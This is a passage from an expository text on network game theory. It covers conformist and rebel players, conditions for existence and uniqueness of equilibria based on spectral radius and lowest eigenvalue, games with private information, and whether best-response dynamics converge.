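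The shares of conformists and rebels who act can be steady even when individual players' choices are not. In one simulated network, 10% of conformists' links lead to other conformists, 50% to rebels, 30% to players who always act and 10% to players who never do. For rebels, 30% of links lead to other rebels, 50% to conformists and 10% to each kind of stubborn player. Cao and colleagues report no pure equilibrium for this network, but their formula gives a stable balance point at which about 64% of conformists and 27% of rebels act. In another network, where rebels have few links to each other and many to conformists, the shares rise and fall. Cao and colleagues plot these swings but do not give a figure for their size.

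The approximation is rough. Cao and colleagues compare the predicted shares with the shares in simulated games of 500 or 1,000 players, over a wide range of link patterns and starting points, and record the larger of the two errors. This error averages 16 to 18 percentage points. Roughly a third of it comes from cases where the simulation and the prediction end at entirely different outcomes, which happens mainly when there are two stable outcomes.

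They also apply the method to friendship data from 13 Spanish schools, using students' answers about sharing money and their ratings of each other to set the payoffs in a model of cooperation. In the only three schools with both conformists and rebels, the predicted cooperation rates are within about five percentage points of the simulated ones. But only four of the 750 students in those schools are rebels, and most of the others are stubborn, so the comparison barely tests how well the method handles conflict between the types.

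### Neighbours seen only some of the time

So far, players have responded to all their neighbours. Cao and colleagues also study players who see each neighbour's action with a probability between 0 and 1 and choose a best response to the actions they see. A player who sees nobody keeps its current action. An equilibrium in their model is a profile in which no player would gain by switching, whichever neighbours it saw.

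This requirement is much stricter because a player may see only one neighbour. Whatever their own thresholds, coordinators must then match every neighbour and anti-coordinators must differ from every neighbour. In the row of two conformists and a rebel, the middle conformist will sometimes see only the rebel and switch, so the earlier equilibrium no longer holds. A triangle of rebels has six pure equilibria under full observation but none under this requirement, because two of the rebels always choose the same action.

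Cao and colleagues show that an equilibrium of this kind exists exactly when three requirements hold. First, no coordinator is linked to an anti-coordinator. Second, all stubborn neighbours of a connected group of coordinators choose the same action. Third, each connected group of anti-coordinators is bipartite, and its two sides can take opposite actions without any member matching a stubborn neighbour.

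If every connected group of coordinators or anti-coordinators also has a stubborn neighbour, the equilibrium is unique and players reach it from any starting profile. The stubborn player determines what its neighbours must do, they determine what their own neighbours must do, and so on through the group. Without a stubborn neighbour, two linked coordinators could match on either action.

When no pure-strategy equilibrium exists, players keep switching actions, but over time the frequencies of the action profiles approach a unique long-run distribution. In the simulations, the average shares under this distribution are generally close to a stable point of the approximation. In networks without a pure-strategy equilibrium, these shares are much the same whether players see each neighbour with probability 0.1 or 0.5.

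## Continuous actions and private information

Neary's triangle has no pure equilibrium because each player must either act or stay idle. Suppose each player instead chooses an amount x_i between 0 and 1. Its payoff is x_i times its gain from acting, which is 1.5 minus twice its predecessor's amount minus its successor's amount. If all three choose ½, each gain is 1.5 − 1 − ½ = 0, so no player can do better with another amount. This is a pure equilibrium, even though influence is still unequal and the network is still an odd cycle.

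The original game has a mixed equilibrium with the same numbers, in which each player acts with probability ½. With continuous actions, ½ is a definite action, such as half a day's work. The players here are indifferent between all amounts, but an equilibrium does not require indifference. If choosing x_i also reduces the player's payoff by ½x_i², the best response is 1.5 minus the same two effects whenever this lies between 0 and 1. All three players choosing 0.375 is then an equilibrium, and any player who switched alone would get a strictly lower payoff.

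### Existence without a condition on incentives

Nash's existence proof needed randomisation because the average of two separate actions is usually not an action. When actions are amounts on an interval, it is. The proof therefore works without randomisation under three conditions:

- Each player chooses from an interval that is bounded and includes its endpoints.
- Payoffs are continuous in everyone's actions.
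- Each player's payoff is concave in its own action, so each extra unit adds no more than the one before.

Concavity implies that any amount between two best responses is also a best response, so Kakutani's theorem gives a pure equilibrium. If payoffs are strictly concave, each player has a single best response that changes continuously with the others' actions. The simpler Brouwer's theorem is then enough, because under it a continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself has a fixed point.

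With two players, a graph shows why. Suppose two firms each choose a quantity between 0 and 5, and let g(q) be firm 1's best response to firm 2's best response to q. The graph of g starts at or above the diagonal, since g(0) is at least 0, and ends at or below it, since g(5) is at most 5. The graph has no jumps, so it meets the diagonal somewhere, and that point gives an equilibrium.

Neither theorem restricts the direction of incentives, the shape of the network or the balance of influence. Bramoullé and Kranton note that the argument from Brouwer's theorem also covers one-way links. Tarski's theorem, by contrast, allows best responses to jump, but not to fall when neighbours' actions rise. It therefore does not apply to the three firms whose quantities alternated between 0 and 5, but Brouwer's theorem does.

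A conformist and a rebel can also have a pure equilibrium if they choose amounts between 0 and 1 and their payoffs are concave. Suppose the conformist chooses x_1 and has payoff −(x_1 − x_2)², while the rebel chooses x_2 and has payoff −(x_2 − (1 − x_1))². In equilibrium, both choose ½. But if the rebel's payoff is instead (x_2 − x_1)², it is convex in x_2, so the rebel always prefers 0 or 1. There is then no pure equilibrium, because the conformist matches the rebel's choice and the rebel then moves to the other end.

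Start-up costs can have the same effect. Suppose three players are arranged in a one-way triangle, and player i earns x_i(1 − ½y) − ½x_i² from choosing x_i, where y is its predecessor's amount. All three choosing ⅔ is an equilibrium. Suppose that choosing any positive amount also costs 0.3. A player then stays idle if its predecessor chooses more than about 0.45, and otherwise chooses at least 0.77. Each player therefore does the opposite of its predecessor, as in Neary's triangle, and there is no pure equilibrium.

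Games that meet the conditions have a pure-strategy equilibrium. The remaining questions are what happens when actions have no upper limit, whether there is more than one equilibrium, and whether players return to an equilibrium after a small disturbance.

### The linear model

Most work on these questions uses a model with linear best responses. Let s_i be the sum of the actions of player i's neighbours, and let δ be a positive number that measures the strength of influence. Player i's best response is

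max(0, 1 + δs_i) under strategic complements
max(0, 1 − δs_i) under strategic substitutes

A player with no neighbours chooses 1. These best responses follow from the payoff x_i − ½x_i² ± δx_i s_i, which can describe pupils who influence each other's effort or firms that sell competing products. Bramoullé and Kranton show that other payoffs lead to the same best responses, including the payoffs from a local public good with a constant unit cost.

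They also connect the linear model to two-action games. If a player may choose only certain values, its best response under these payoffs is the permitted value closest to the one it would choose freely. In the version with substitutes, if δ = 1 and only 0 and 1 are permitted, the best responses are those of the best-shot game. A player with no acting neighbour chooses 1, and a player with at least one acting neighbour wants 0 or less, so it chooses 0.

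The answers depend on two eigenvalues of the network. Suppose we give each player a number, not all of them 0, and then replace each number by the sum of the neighbours' numbers. If this multiplies every number by the same factor, that factor is an eigenvalue. On a triangle, the numbers 1, 1, 1 become 2, 2, 2, so 2 is an eigenvalue. The numbers 1, −1, 0 become −1, 1, 0, so −1 is another. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue. For the triangle, it is 2, and the lowest eigenvalue is −1.

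### Complements without an upper limit

On a triangle with strategic complements, each action in equilibrium is 1 plus δ times the sum of the other two. If all three choose x, then x = 1 + 2δx, which gives

x = 1/(1 − 2δ)

At δ = 0.4, each player chooses 5. As δ approaches ½, the actions grow without limit, and no equilibrium exists when δ is ½ or more. At δ = 0.6, players who start at 1 move to 2.2, then 3.64, then about 5.37, and each increase is larger than the last.

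For a general network, an equilibrium exists if and only if δ times the spectral radius is below 1. Bramoullé and Kranton trace the analysis of this case to a 2006 article by Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou. To see why the condition is necessary, take a connected network with two-way links and spectral radius ρ. There are positive weights, one for each player, that give ρ as an eigenvalue. Let T be the total of all players' equilibrium actions, each multiplied by its player's weight, and let W be the sum of the weights. Weighting and adding the equations x_i = 1 + δs_i gives

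T = W + δρT

Since T and W are both positive, δρ must be below 1.

When the condition holds, each player's action equals a weighted count of the routes through which influence reaches that player. The count is 1, plus δ for each neighbour, δ² for each two-step route, and so on. Routes may pass through the same player more than once. In the triangle, each player has 2^k routes of k steps, so the total is 1 + 2δ + (2δ)² + …, which is finite only if 2δ is below 1. These weighted counts are closely related to Bonacich centrality, and Ballester and colleagues showed that equilibrium actions depend on it.

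For three players in a row, the spectral radius is √2, so an equilibrium exists for δ up to about 0.71. At δ = ½, where the triangle has no equilibrium, the middle player chooses 4 and the end players each choose 3.

An upper limit on actions restores existence for every δ. On the triangle at δ = 0.6 with a limit of 10, all three players choose 10, although each would prefer 13. Such limits are often realistic, since a pupil, for example, cannot study for more than 24 hours a day. But when the model predicts that everyone reaches the limit, the predicted actions depend on where the modeller set it.

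In the linear model, complements never produce more than one equilibrium, whether or not actions have an upper limit. Suppose there were two. There would then be a least equilibrium x and a greatest one y, and some player i would have the smallest ratio t = x_i/y_i, which is below 1. Every neighbour's action in x is at least t times its action in y. If the neighbours' actions in y were all multiplied by t, player i's best response would still be more than t·y_i, because player i would choose 1 even without their influence. So x_i must be more than t·y_i, which contradicts the definition of t.

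The earlier network of two linked triangles had four equilibria when each player acted only if two neighbours did. With linear best responses and δ = ¼, the same network has one equilibrium, in which the two players on the joining link choose about 2.86 and the other four about 2.29. Two changes besides continuous actions also contribute to this difference. Every player now does something even when no neighbour acts, whereas the earlier players did nothing until enough neighbours acted, and the response to neighbours' actions never gets steeper.

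### Substitutes and the lowest eigenvalue

Under strategic substitutes, nobody chooses more than 1, because neighbours' actions can only reduce a player's best response. Capping actions at 1 therefore does not change any best response, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees an equilibrium for every δ and every network.

There may be several equilibria, as a square shows. Opposite corners have the same two neighbours, so they choose the same action. Call it a for one pair and b for the other:

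a = max(0, 1 − 2δb)
b = max(0, 1 − 2δa)

If a and b are both positive, subtracting the second equation from the first gives a − b = 2δ(a − b). So unless δ = ½, a and b are equal, and each is 1/(1 + 2δ). If one of them is 0, the other is 1, and choosing 0 is a best response only if δ ≥ ½.

At δ = 0.4, the only equilibrium is therefore for everyone to choose 5/9, or about 0.56. At δ = 0.6, there are three equilibria. In one, everyone chooses 5/11, or about 0.45. In the other two, one pair of opposite corners chooses 1 and the other pair chooses 0. These two are also the equilibria of the best-shot game on a square, and a small disturbance can move players from the symmetric equilibrium to one of them.

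A 2014 article by Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours shows that the equilibrium is unique if δ is below 1 divided by the size of the lowest eigenvalue. The article was the first to apply potential functions to network games with continuous actions. For substitutes with two-way links of equal strength, the potential is

P = Σ_i (x_i − ½x_i²) − δ·Σ_links x_i x_j

A profile is an equilibrium exactly when it satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising P over the permitted actions. If P is strictly concave, there is only one equilibrium.

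To check concavity, suppose that each player i moves at a constant rate v_i. P curves downwards along this path if

Σ_i v_i² + 2δ·Σ_links v_i v_j > 0

The second sum is most negative when linked players move in opposite directions. On the square, one pair of opposite corners can rise while the other falls, so v = (1, −1, 1, −1). The left side is then 4 − 8δ, which is positive only when δ < ½. The lowest eigenvalue measures how far a network allows such movements. It is −2 on the square but only −1 on a triangle, where at least two players must move in the same direction unless one stands still.

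In the following networks, everyone has the same number of neighbours. Bramoullé and Kranton report that the uniqueness condition is both necessary and sufficient for such networks. The prism is two triangles, with each player linked to its counterpart in the other triangle.

| Network | Spectral radius | Lowest eigenvalue | Unlimited complements: equilibrium exists for δ below | Substitutes: equilibrium is unique for δ below |
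|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 2 | −1 | ½ | 1 |
| Square | 2 | −2 | ½ | ½ |
| Five-cycle | 2 | −1.62 | ½ | 0.62 |
| Prism | 3 | −2 | ⅓ | ½ |
| Two groups of three, all links between groups | 3 | −3 | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Complete network of 100 players | 99 | −1 | 1/99 | 1 |

The prism and the network of two groups both have six players and nine links, so the number of links does not distinguish them. In a bipartite network, the lowest eigenvalue equals the spectral radius in absolute value. When players on one side increase their actions, those on the other side reduce theirs, which encourages the first side to increase further. In the prism, two of a player's neighbours are linked to each other, so when both cut back, each has a reason to raise its action again because the other has cut back.

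Bipartite networks therefore most reliably have a pure-strategy equilibrium in two-action substitutes games, but when actions are continuous, they tend to lose uniqueness at weaker levels of interaction than other networks. Both results follow from the absence of odd cycles, which allows actions to alternate from neighbour to neighbour.

If influence is reciprocal, the uniqueness condition also covers players who would choose different amounts on their own and networks that mix complements and substitutes. For a mixed network, the condition uses the lowest eigenvalue of the matrix of signed links. Bramoullé and Kranton report no general existence result for mixed networks when influence is too strong for the condition and actions have no upper limit. They conjecture that an equilibrium exists in this case if substitutes somehow dominate complements.

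### How position and shocks affect actions

The two kinds of incentive favour different positions. Bramoullé and Kranton compare them on a row of five players. At δ = 0.3, the equilibrium actions from one end to the other are approximately:

| Incentives | End | Next | Middle | Next | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 1.66 | 2.19 | 2.32 | 2.19 | 1.66 |
| Substitutes | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

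Under complements, actions rise towards the middle because more routes lead there than to any other position. Under substitutes, an end player chooses a high action because it has only one neighbour. This lowers the action of the player beside it, which in turn raises the middle player's action.

A change in one player's incentives also spreads differently when some players are idle than when all are active. On the square with substitutes and δ = 0.4, if the amount player 1 would choose alone rises from 1 to 1.09, its equilibrium action rises by 0.17, its two neighbours' actions fall by 0.10 each, and the opposite player's action rises by 0.08. At δ = 0.6, a player who is idle in an alternating equilibrium would choose −0.2 if actions could be negative. Changing the amount that player would choose alone by 0.09 therefore leaves it idle and affects nobody else. Bramoullé and Kranton compare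 players at a limit to a dam, because small changes elsewhere cannot pass through them.

### Nonlinear, one-way and many-sided choices

The uniqueness proof for substitutes relies on a potential, which generally requires reciprocal influence. Parise and Ozdaglar (2017), in *A variational inequality framework for network games*, replace the potential with a condition that applies more widely. Let F_i(x) be player i's marginal cost, net of benefits, of raising its own action at profile x. If net costs are convex in each player's own action, x is an equilibrium exactly when every permitted profile y satisfies

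Σ_i F_i(x)·(y_i − x_i) ≥ 0

This variational inequality means that no player can lower its net cost by a small permitted move. It is well defined even without a potential, which exists only if the functions F_i are the partial derivatives of a single function.

Uniqueness follows if F is strongly monotone, which means that for some positive α and any two profiles x and y,

Σ_i [F_i(x) − F_i(y)]·(x_i − y_i) ≥ α·Σ_i (x_i − y_i)²

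Suppose x and y were different equilibria. If we wrote the inequality for each, using the other as the alternative, and added the two, the left side would be at most 0. But the right side is positive, so there can't be two different equilibria. Strong monotonicity also guarantees that an equilibrium exists, even if actions have no upper limit.

To connect this with the network, Parise and Ozdaglar compare two numbers. One, κ_1, is the least amount by which a player's marginal cost rises with its own action. The other, κ_2, is the most by which it changes with the weighted sum of neighbours' actions. There is a unique equilibrium if κ_1 exceeds κ_2 times a measure of the network, and they give three possible measures:

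- The spectral norm is the most that the matrix of links can stretch a list of numbers, with length measured as in geometry. It equals the spectral radius when links are reciprocal, and it works for any mix of incentives.
- The largest total weight that any player places on its neighbours also works for any mix of incentives. It is most useful when links run one way.
- The size of the lowest eigenvalue works for strategic substitutes on reciprocal networks, if actions are one-dimensional or neighbours affect every player in the same way.

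The second measure implies a property that is enough for uniqueness when each player's permitted actions do not depend on the other players' actions. This property is weaker than strong monotonicity, which the second measure does not always imply.

In a one-way star, a single player influences everyone else and nobody influences that player. With N players, the spectral norm is √(N − 1), so the range of δ for which it guarantees a unique equilibrium shrinks as the star grows. The largest total weight is 1 for a star of any size. In another example, one trend-setter influences the other players much more strongly than they influence each other. The spectral norm then guarantees a unique equilibrium for δ up to about 0.57, and the largest total weight extends this to 0.83.

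These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the one-way star, the central player chooses 1 and everyone else responds to that, so the equilibrium is unique however strong the influence is.

Best responses may also rise and then fall. Parise and Ozdaglar model a race in which players work harder when their rivals do, up to a point, and then become discouraged. With two players whose efforts lie between 1 and 5, player i's best response to a rival's effort z is

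min(1 + γz(5 − z), 5)

An equilibrium exists for every positive γ, because the best response is continuous and effort is bounded. The general condition guarantees uniqueness for γ below 0.2, but direct calculation shows the equilibrium is unique up to about 0.49. Above that, two more equilibria appear in which one player works hard and the other does little. For γ of 1 or more, their efforts in these equilibria are 5 and 1.

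The framework also covers players who choose several amounts at once, possibly under a budget. Suppose three players on a triangle divide effort between activities A and B. Neighbours' effort in an activity encourages a player's own effort in it with strength 0.3, and each unit of a player's effort in one activity lowers its best effort in the other by β. Each would choose 1 in either activity if it had no neighbours and did nothing else. The condition for uniqueness is

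1 − β > 0.3 · 2

At β = 0.2 the condition holds, and everyone puts about 1.67 into each activity. At β = 0.5 it fails, and there are three equilibria with identical players: all put 1.11 into each activity, all put 2.5 into A and nothing into B, or all put 2.5 into B and nothing into A. The greater conflict between the two activities makes it easier for the whole group to specialise, even though encouragement from neighbours is no stronger than before.

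Players may also interact through several networks. In *United We Fall*, Ebrahimi and Naghizadeh (2024) consider firms whose cybersecurity investments affect each other through both communications and energy systems. When the effects of the networks are added, the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the separate networks both help determine whether an equilibrium is unique.

For example, suppose four players interact as substitutes on a square and also on a second network that links only opposite corners. The square alone guarantees a unique equilibrium for δ below ½, and the second network alone does so for δ below 1. If each network has half the weight, every pair of players is linked with weight ½. The lowest eigenvalue is then −½, so the equilibrium is unique for δ below 2. The second network dampens the alternating movement that limited uniqueness on the square, because opposite corners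 that raise their actions together now reduce each other's incentive to do so.

A guarantee of uniqueness also limits how sensitive the prediction is to errors. Parise and Ozdaglar prove that, under their conditions, the equilibrium moves by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the payoff parameters. When a game has several equilibria, a small error in measuring δ can change how many there are.

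### Private costs and cut-off rules

Uncertainty about other players' payoffs can also restore continuity to a yes-or-no choice. Suppose two linked players play the best-shot game, and each knows its own cost of acting but knows only that the other's cost is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the other player acts with probability p, a player gains 1 − p minus its own cost by acting, so its best response is to act if its cost is below the cut-off 1 − p.

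If both players use the same cut-off k, each acts with probability k, so k = 1 − k and the cut-off is ½. A player with a cost of 0.3 acts, and one with a cost of 0.6 stays idle. Both use pure strategies, but each is uncertain what the other will do because costs are private.

A two-action game on any network has an equilibrium if players' private costs are independent and no single cost value has positive probability. Each player's expected gain from acting then changes continuously with the other players' probabilities of acting, and so does the probability that the player's cost is below that gain. Because these probabilities lie between 0 and 1, Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point. At the fixed point, each player acts when its cost is below its expected gain, and this cut-off rule is a best response to the others' rules. A player's cost equals its cut-off with probability zero, so the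 equilibrium needs no randomisation.

In Neary's triangle, suppose each player's gain from acting also includes a private amount that is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. If each player acts only when this amount is positive, its neighbours expect it to act with probability ½. A player's expected gain from acting is then 1.5 − 1 − ½ = 0 before adding its private amount, so acting only when that amount is positive is a best response. The same rule works however small the range is.

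An observer who knows the distribution of costs can predict how often each player acts, and an observer who also knows a player's cost can predict that player's choice. But the outcome need not be a pure equilibrium of the game with known costs. In the best-shot pair, there is a one-in-four chance that both costs are above ½ and neither player acts. Either player would then gain by acting if it learned that the other had not acted.

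### Knowing only one's own number of neighbours

Galeotti and colleagues study players who know how many neighbours they will have but not who those neighbours are. A student preparing for a diplomatic career, for instance, chooses which languages to learn before meeting future colleagues. Each player has beliefs about how many neighbours its neighbours have. A strategy assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to each possible number of neighbours. In a symmetric equilibrium, all players follow the same strategy, so those with the same number of neighbours behave alike.

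They prove that a symmetric equilibrium always exists in their model, though it may be mixed. A pure one exists if, whenever better-connected players choose higher actions, having more neighbours makes higher actions more attractive. This condition holds, for example, under strategic complements if an idle neighbour counts the same as no neighbour and well-connected players do not tend to have poorly connected neighbours. With continuous actions and strictly concave payoffs, each player has only one best response, so symmetric equilibria are pure under substitutes as well.

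Randomisation may therefore be needed only in two-action games of strategic substitutes. Galeotti and colleagues show that, under similar conditions, such a game has only one symmetric equilibrium in which better-connected players act no more often than others. In that equilibrium, players with fewer neighbours than a threshold t act, players with more than t do not, and players with exactly t act with a positive probability that may be below 1.

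One of their examples is a best-shot game in which acting costs 25/64, or about 0.39. Suppose first that each neighbour is equally likely to have one or two neighbours. In equilibrium, players with one neighbour act and players with two do not. If a player with one neighbour did not act, it would go without the good with probability ½, which is more than the cost of acting. For a player with two neighbours, this probability is ¼, which is less than the cost.

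Now suppose that neighbours are equally likely to have two or three neighbours. If all players with two neighbours acted, each would again have only a ¼ chance of going without, and would rather stay idle. If nobody acted, every player would rather act. There is therefore no pure symmetric equilibrium. In a mixed equilibrium, players with two neighbours act with probability ¾ and those with three stay idle. A given neighbour then acts with probability ⅜, so a player with two neighbours who stays idle goes without with probability (⅝)² = 25/64. This equals the cost of acting, so the player is indifferent.

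In a large population, the ¾ could arise without randomisation if three quarters of the players with two neighbours always act and the rest never do. This works as long as both groups are equally likely to meet any particular neighbour. The equilibrium is then pure but no longer symmetric. Slight private differences in cost would produce a similar division, in which the players with the lowest costs act.

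When links are added in the example, the threshold rises from one neighbour to two, so players with two neighbours become more willing to act. But the probability that a given neighbour acts falls from ½ to ⅜. Under strategic complements, Galeotti and colleagues find that greater connectivity can support an equilibrium in which players with any given number of neighbours take higher actions.

### What degree-based equilibria predict

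When players know the whole network, a link's effect can depend on where it is added. Galeotti and colleagues start with two separate stars, each with a centre and five end players, in a best-shot equilibrium where only the two centres act. Linking one centre to an end player of the other star leaves this an equilibrium. But if the two centres are linked, they can no longer both act in equilibrium. Instead, either one centre and the other star's five end players act, or all ten end players do.

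Players who know only their own number of neighbours cannot respond to other details of the network, so predictions become simpler. The best-shot game on a star has two equilibria under full information, but when strategies depend only on degree, the well-connected centre does not act in the symmetric equilibrium. Well-connected players may also earn more while doing less. With either complements or substitutes, if players benefit from others' higher actions, those with more neighbours earn at least as much in expectation as those with fewer, under the same kinds of conditions on links as before.

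Under complements, several equilibria can remain. Suppose a player who acts earns the number of its acting neighbours minus 1½, and each neighbour is equally likely to have two or four neighbours of its own. In one equilibrium nobody acts, in another everyone does, and in a third only players with four neighbours act. In the third, a player with four neighbours expects two of them to act, while a player with two neighbours expects only one to act.

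The predictions also depend on what players believe about their neighbours' connections. If players always meet others with the same number of neighbours as themselves, each such group can coordinate separately, and well-connected players may act less than poorly connected ones even under complements. This can also happen when players have more information. Galeotti and colleagues give an example in which players also know how many neighbours their neighbours have. In one equilibrium, two players linked only to each other both act, while everyone else stays idle. There is also an equilibrium in which actions rise with connections.

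Economists have also used small amounts of private information about payoffs to select one equilibrium in coordination games. Galeotti and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that the equilibrium selected then depends on the details of the information assumed. They argue that uncertainty about future neighbours is less arbitrary, because people often make decisions before they know whom they will meet.

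However, a pure equilibrium of this kind predicts behaviour only before the network is known. In the first best-shot example, a player with two neighbours has a one-in-four chance of finding that neither acts, and would then want to act. Two players who are linked only to each other both act, although one acting would be enough for both. The prediction therefore suits choices that are hard to reverse, such as getting an education or a vaccination. If players can see what their neighbours did and change their actions, the outcome need not last.

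## Whether players who adjust step by step reach an equilibrium

If players can see what their neighbours did and change their own actions, an equilibrium is a useful prediction only if the changes lead there. Economists study this with best-response dynamics, in which players, in turn or at once, switch to a best response to the current profile. It helps to keep four properties apart:

- An equilibrium exists.
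- From every starting profile, some order of moves leads to an equilibrium.
- From every starting profile, every order of moves leads to one, as long as each player keeps getting turns.
- Players return to a particular equilibrium after a small disturbance.

If every order in which players adjust leads to an equilibrium, then some order does, and if some order does, an equilibrium exists. Neither implication holds in reverse. Even a game in which every order leads to an equilibrium can have an equilibrium that a small disturbance destroys.

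### Three cycles

Bayer and colleagues give an example in which an equilibrium exists but players do not reach it. Three players in a one-way triangle choose amounts between 0 and 1, and each player's best response is 1 minus its predecessor's amount. The only equilibrium is for all three to choose ½. Suppose player 1 starts at 1 and the others at 0, and players revise in the order 3, 1, 2:

| Who revises | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
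|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After six moves the players are back at their starting actions. Activity has moved from player 1 to player 3 to player 2, against the direction of influence. No other order of moves leads to an equilibrium, because the best response to 0 is 1 and the best response to 1 is 0, so no player ever chooses ½.

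With four players in a one-way cycle, whether they reach an equilibrium can depend on the order in which they revise. Suppose players 1 and 2 start at 1 and players 3 and 4 start at 0. If player 2 revises and then player 3 does, the profile becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, which is an equilibrium. If the players instead repeatedly revise in the order 2, 4, 3, 1, they return to the starting profile every eight moves and never reach an equilibrium, even though each player revises once in every four moves.

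Players who adjust step by step can reach an equilibrium in a cycle of four but not in a cycle of three. A player is misplaced if its amount equals its predecessor's. When a misplaced player switches, it stops being misplaced, and its successor becomes misplaced if it was not before and stops being misplaced if it was. The number of misplaced players therefore either stays the same or falls by two. In a cycle of four this number is always even, so switching in the right order removes them all, but in a cycle of three it is always odd, so at least one always remains.

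The square with two-way links, linear substitutes and δ = 0.6 illustrates the last distinction. Players who revise one at a time, each at regular intervals, always approach one of the game's three equilibria. But a small disturbance moves them away from the symmetric equilibrium, where everyone chooses 5/11.

### Moving in turn and moving at once

Two linked rebels both start at 0, and each wants to differ from the other. If they move at the same time, both switch to 1, then both switch back to 0, and so on forever. If they take turns, the first to move switches to 1, and then neither wants to change again.

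Players can cycle even when actions are strategic complements. Suppose two linked conformists start with one at 0 and the other at 1. If they move simultaneously, each switches to the other's previous action, and they keep swapping forever. If they take turns, the first to move copies the other, and both stay at that action.

In both cases each player responds to an action that its neighbour is about to change. A little inertia is enough to break the pattern. If each rebel who wants to switch does so only with probability ½, there is an even chance in each round that exactly one switches and the game reaches an equilibrium. This takes two rounds on average.

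With continuous actions, players who move simultaneously may not reach an equilibrium even when it is unique, as with the three firms whose quantities alternated between 0 and 5. The same happens on a triangle with linear substitutes and δ = 0.6, where players who start at 0 and move simultaneously alternate between 0 and 1. If they take turns, their amounts approach the only equilibrium, 5/11 each. Parise and Ozdaglar show that the uniqueness conditions based on the spectral norm and on the largest total weight also guarantee that simultaneous best responses converge, while the condition based on the lowest eigenvalue does not. On the triangle, the spectral norm and the largest total weight both equal 2, so these conditions guarantee convergence only for δ below ½, although the equilibrium is unique for δ up to 1.

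### What complements and potentials guarantee

In a finite game of strategic complements, players can reach an equilibrium from any profile through a sequence of moves that each benefit the player making them. First, only players who gain by moving up do so, until none is left. Then only players who gain by moving down do so. A downward move never gives anyone a new reason to move up, so the profile is an equilibrium when the downward moves end. If the next player to move is chosen at random, and every player always has some chance of being chosen, players will therefore eventually reach an equilibrium.

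Even with strategic complements, whether players reach an equilibrium can depend on the order in which they revise. Suppose player 1 wants to copy player 3, player 2 wants to copy player 1, and player 3 wants to copy player 2, and only player 1 acts at first. If player 1 revises first, it copies player 3 and nobody acts, which is an equilibrium. If the players instead revise repeatedly in the order 2, 1, 3, each copies an action that changes on the next move, and the starting profile returns after six moves.

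Strategic complements do limit where such a process can go. Suppose two other groups play the same game, with the same players revising at each step, but one group starts from the lowest profile and the other from the highest. The original group's profile always lies between theirs, and theirs converge to the least and greatest equilibria. If the game has only one equilibrium, all three groups therefore converge to it, whether players move in turn or at once. This is why the two price-setting firms with best prices of (10 + p)/4 approach 10/3 from any starting prices.

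A potential gives a stronger guarantee, but only when players move one at a time. Each switch to a better response then raises the potential, so the players never return to an earlier profile, and in a finite game they must stop at an equilibrium. For two linked rebels, the potential is 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. If both choose action 0, either player can raise the potential to 1 by switching alone, but if both switch at once, their actions still match and the potential stays at 0.

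When actions are continuous, a rising potential does not by itself guarantee convergence, because the increases might become ever smaller without the actions settling. Bayer and colleagues state that, on networks with reciprocal influence, best responses converge if the game has finitely many equilibria and there is a limit to how long any player waits for a turn. The result extends to unequal weights that a change of units makes reciprocal. It also holds when players miss their best response, even by overshooting it, if each revision reduces the distance to it by at least a fixed share.

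Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, study how common each kind of behaviour is among all games in which no player is ever indifferent between two of its own actions. They call a game weakly acyclic if, from every profile, some path of best responses leads to an equilibrium, and acyclic if no such path ever loops. Among the games that have a pure equilibrium, the share that are acyclic goes to zero as the number of players or actions grows. But as the number of players grows, nearly all have a best-response path from every profile outside equilibrium to every equilibrium. With three players and very many actions, only about 1.3% lack this property. In contrast, almost no two-player games with many actions are even weakly acyclic.

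Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved an impossibility result in 2003 about players who know only their own preferences and everyone's last actions, and who follow a fixed rule for choosing their next action. For any such rule, there is a game with a pure equilibrium that the players may never reach. Johnston and colleagues show that best responses with inertia still reach a pure equilibrium in all but a vanishing share of the games that have one, at least when there are many players. In their typical game, however, each player cares about everyone's action, so the result gives little information about sparse networks. Players in a one-way triangle who each want to differ from their predecessor fail to reach an equilibrium because of the network's structure.

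### Weak influence and networks without directed cycles

Whether choices keep circulating in the one-way triangle depends on the strength of influence, δ. Bayer and colleagues let each player's best response be 1 − δx, where x is its predecessor's amount, so each player chooses 1/(1 + δ) in equilibrium. With δ = 0.9 and the same start and order of moves, the players who revise choose 1, then 0.1, 0.91, 0.181 and so on, approaching 0.53. The gap from equilibrium shrinks by a tenth with each move, and it would stay the same only if δ were 1.

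This generalises to any network with linear best responses. Let q be the largest total weight that any player places on others, ignoring signs, and suppose q is below 1. If every player is within a distance r of its equilibrium action, the next player to revise moves to within qr of its equilibrium action. Once everyone has revised, the largest distance is at most qr. Players who keep revising therefore approach the unique equilibrium from any starting point, whether they revise one at a time in any order or all at once.

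Changing units can make more networks satisfy the condition. If player 1 places a weight of 4 on player 2, who places a weight of 0.1 on player 1, a suitable choice of units turns both weights into about 0.63. Bayer and colleagues prove that some choice of units gives totals below 1 exactly when the spectral radius of the matrix of the weights' absolute values is below 1. This is also exactly when some choice of units makes every player's total effect on the others less than 1.

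Networks without directed cycles always meet the condition, however strong the influence. In the example of three towns on a river, the towns' amounts become final one after another, from the furthest upstream to the furthest downstream, whatever order the towns move in, so they reach the unique equilibrium exactly.

When a link helps one player and hurts the other, the two can cycle without reaching an equilibrium. In an example from Bayer and colleagues, a host's best response is 1 + 2x, where x is a parasite's activity, and the parasite's is 1 − ½y, where y is the host's activity, or 0 if that is negative. The equilibrium is 1.5 for the host and 0.25 for the parasite. But if the host starts at 1 and the parasite at 0, the parasite moves to ½, and the host raises its activity to 2 to make up for the damage. The parasite then drops to 0 and lives off the host, and the host returns to 1.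 The product of the two weights, 2 and ½, is 1, ignoring signs. If it were below 1, the players would converge.

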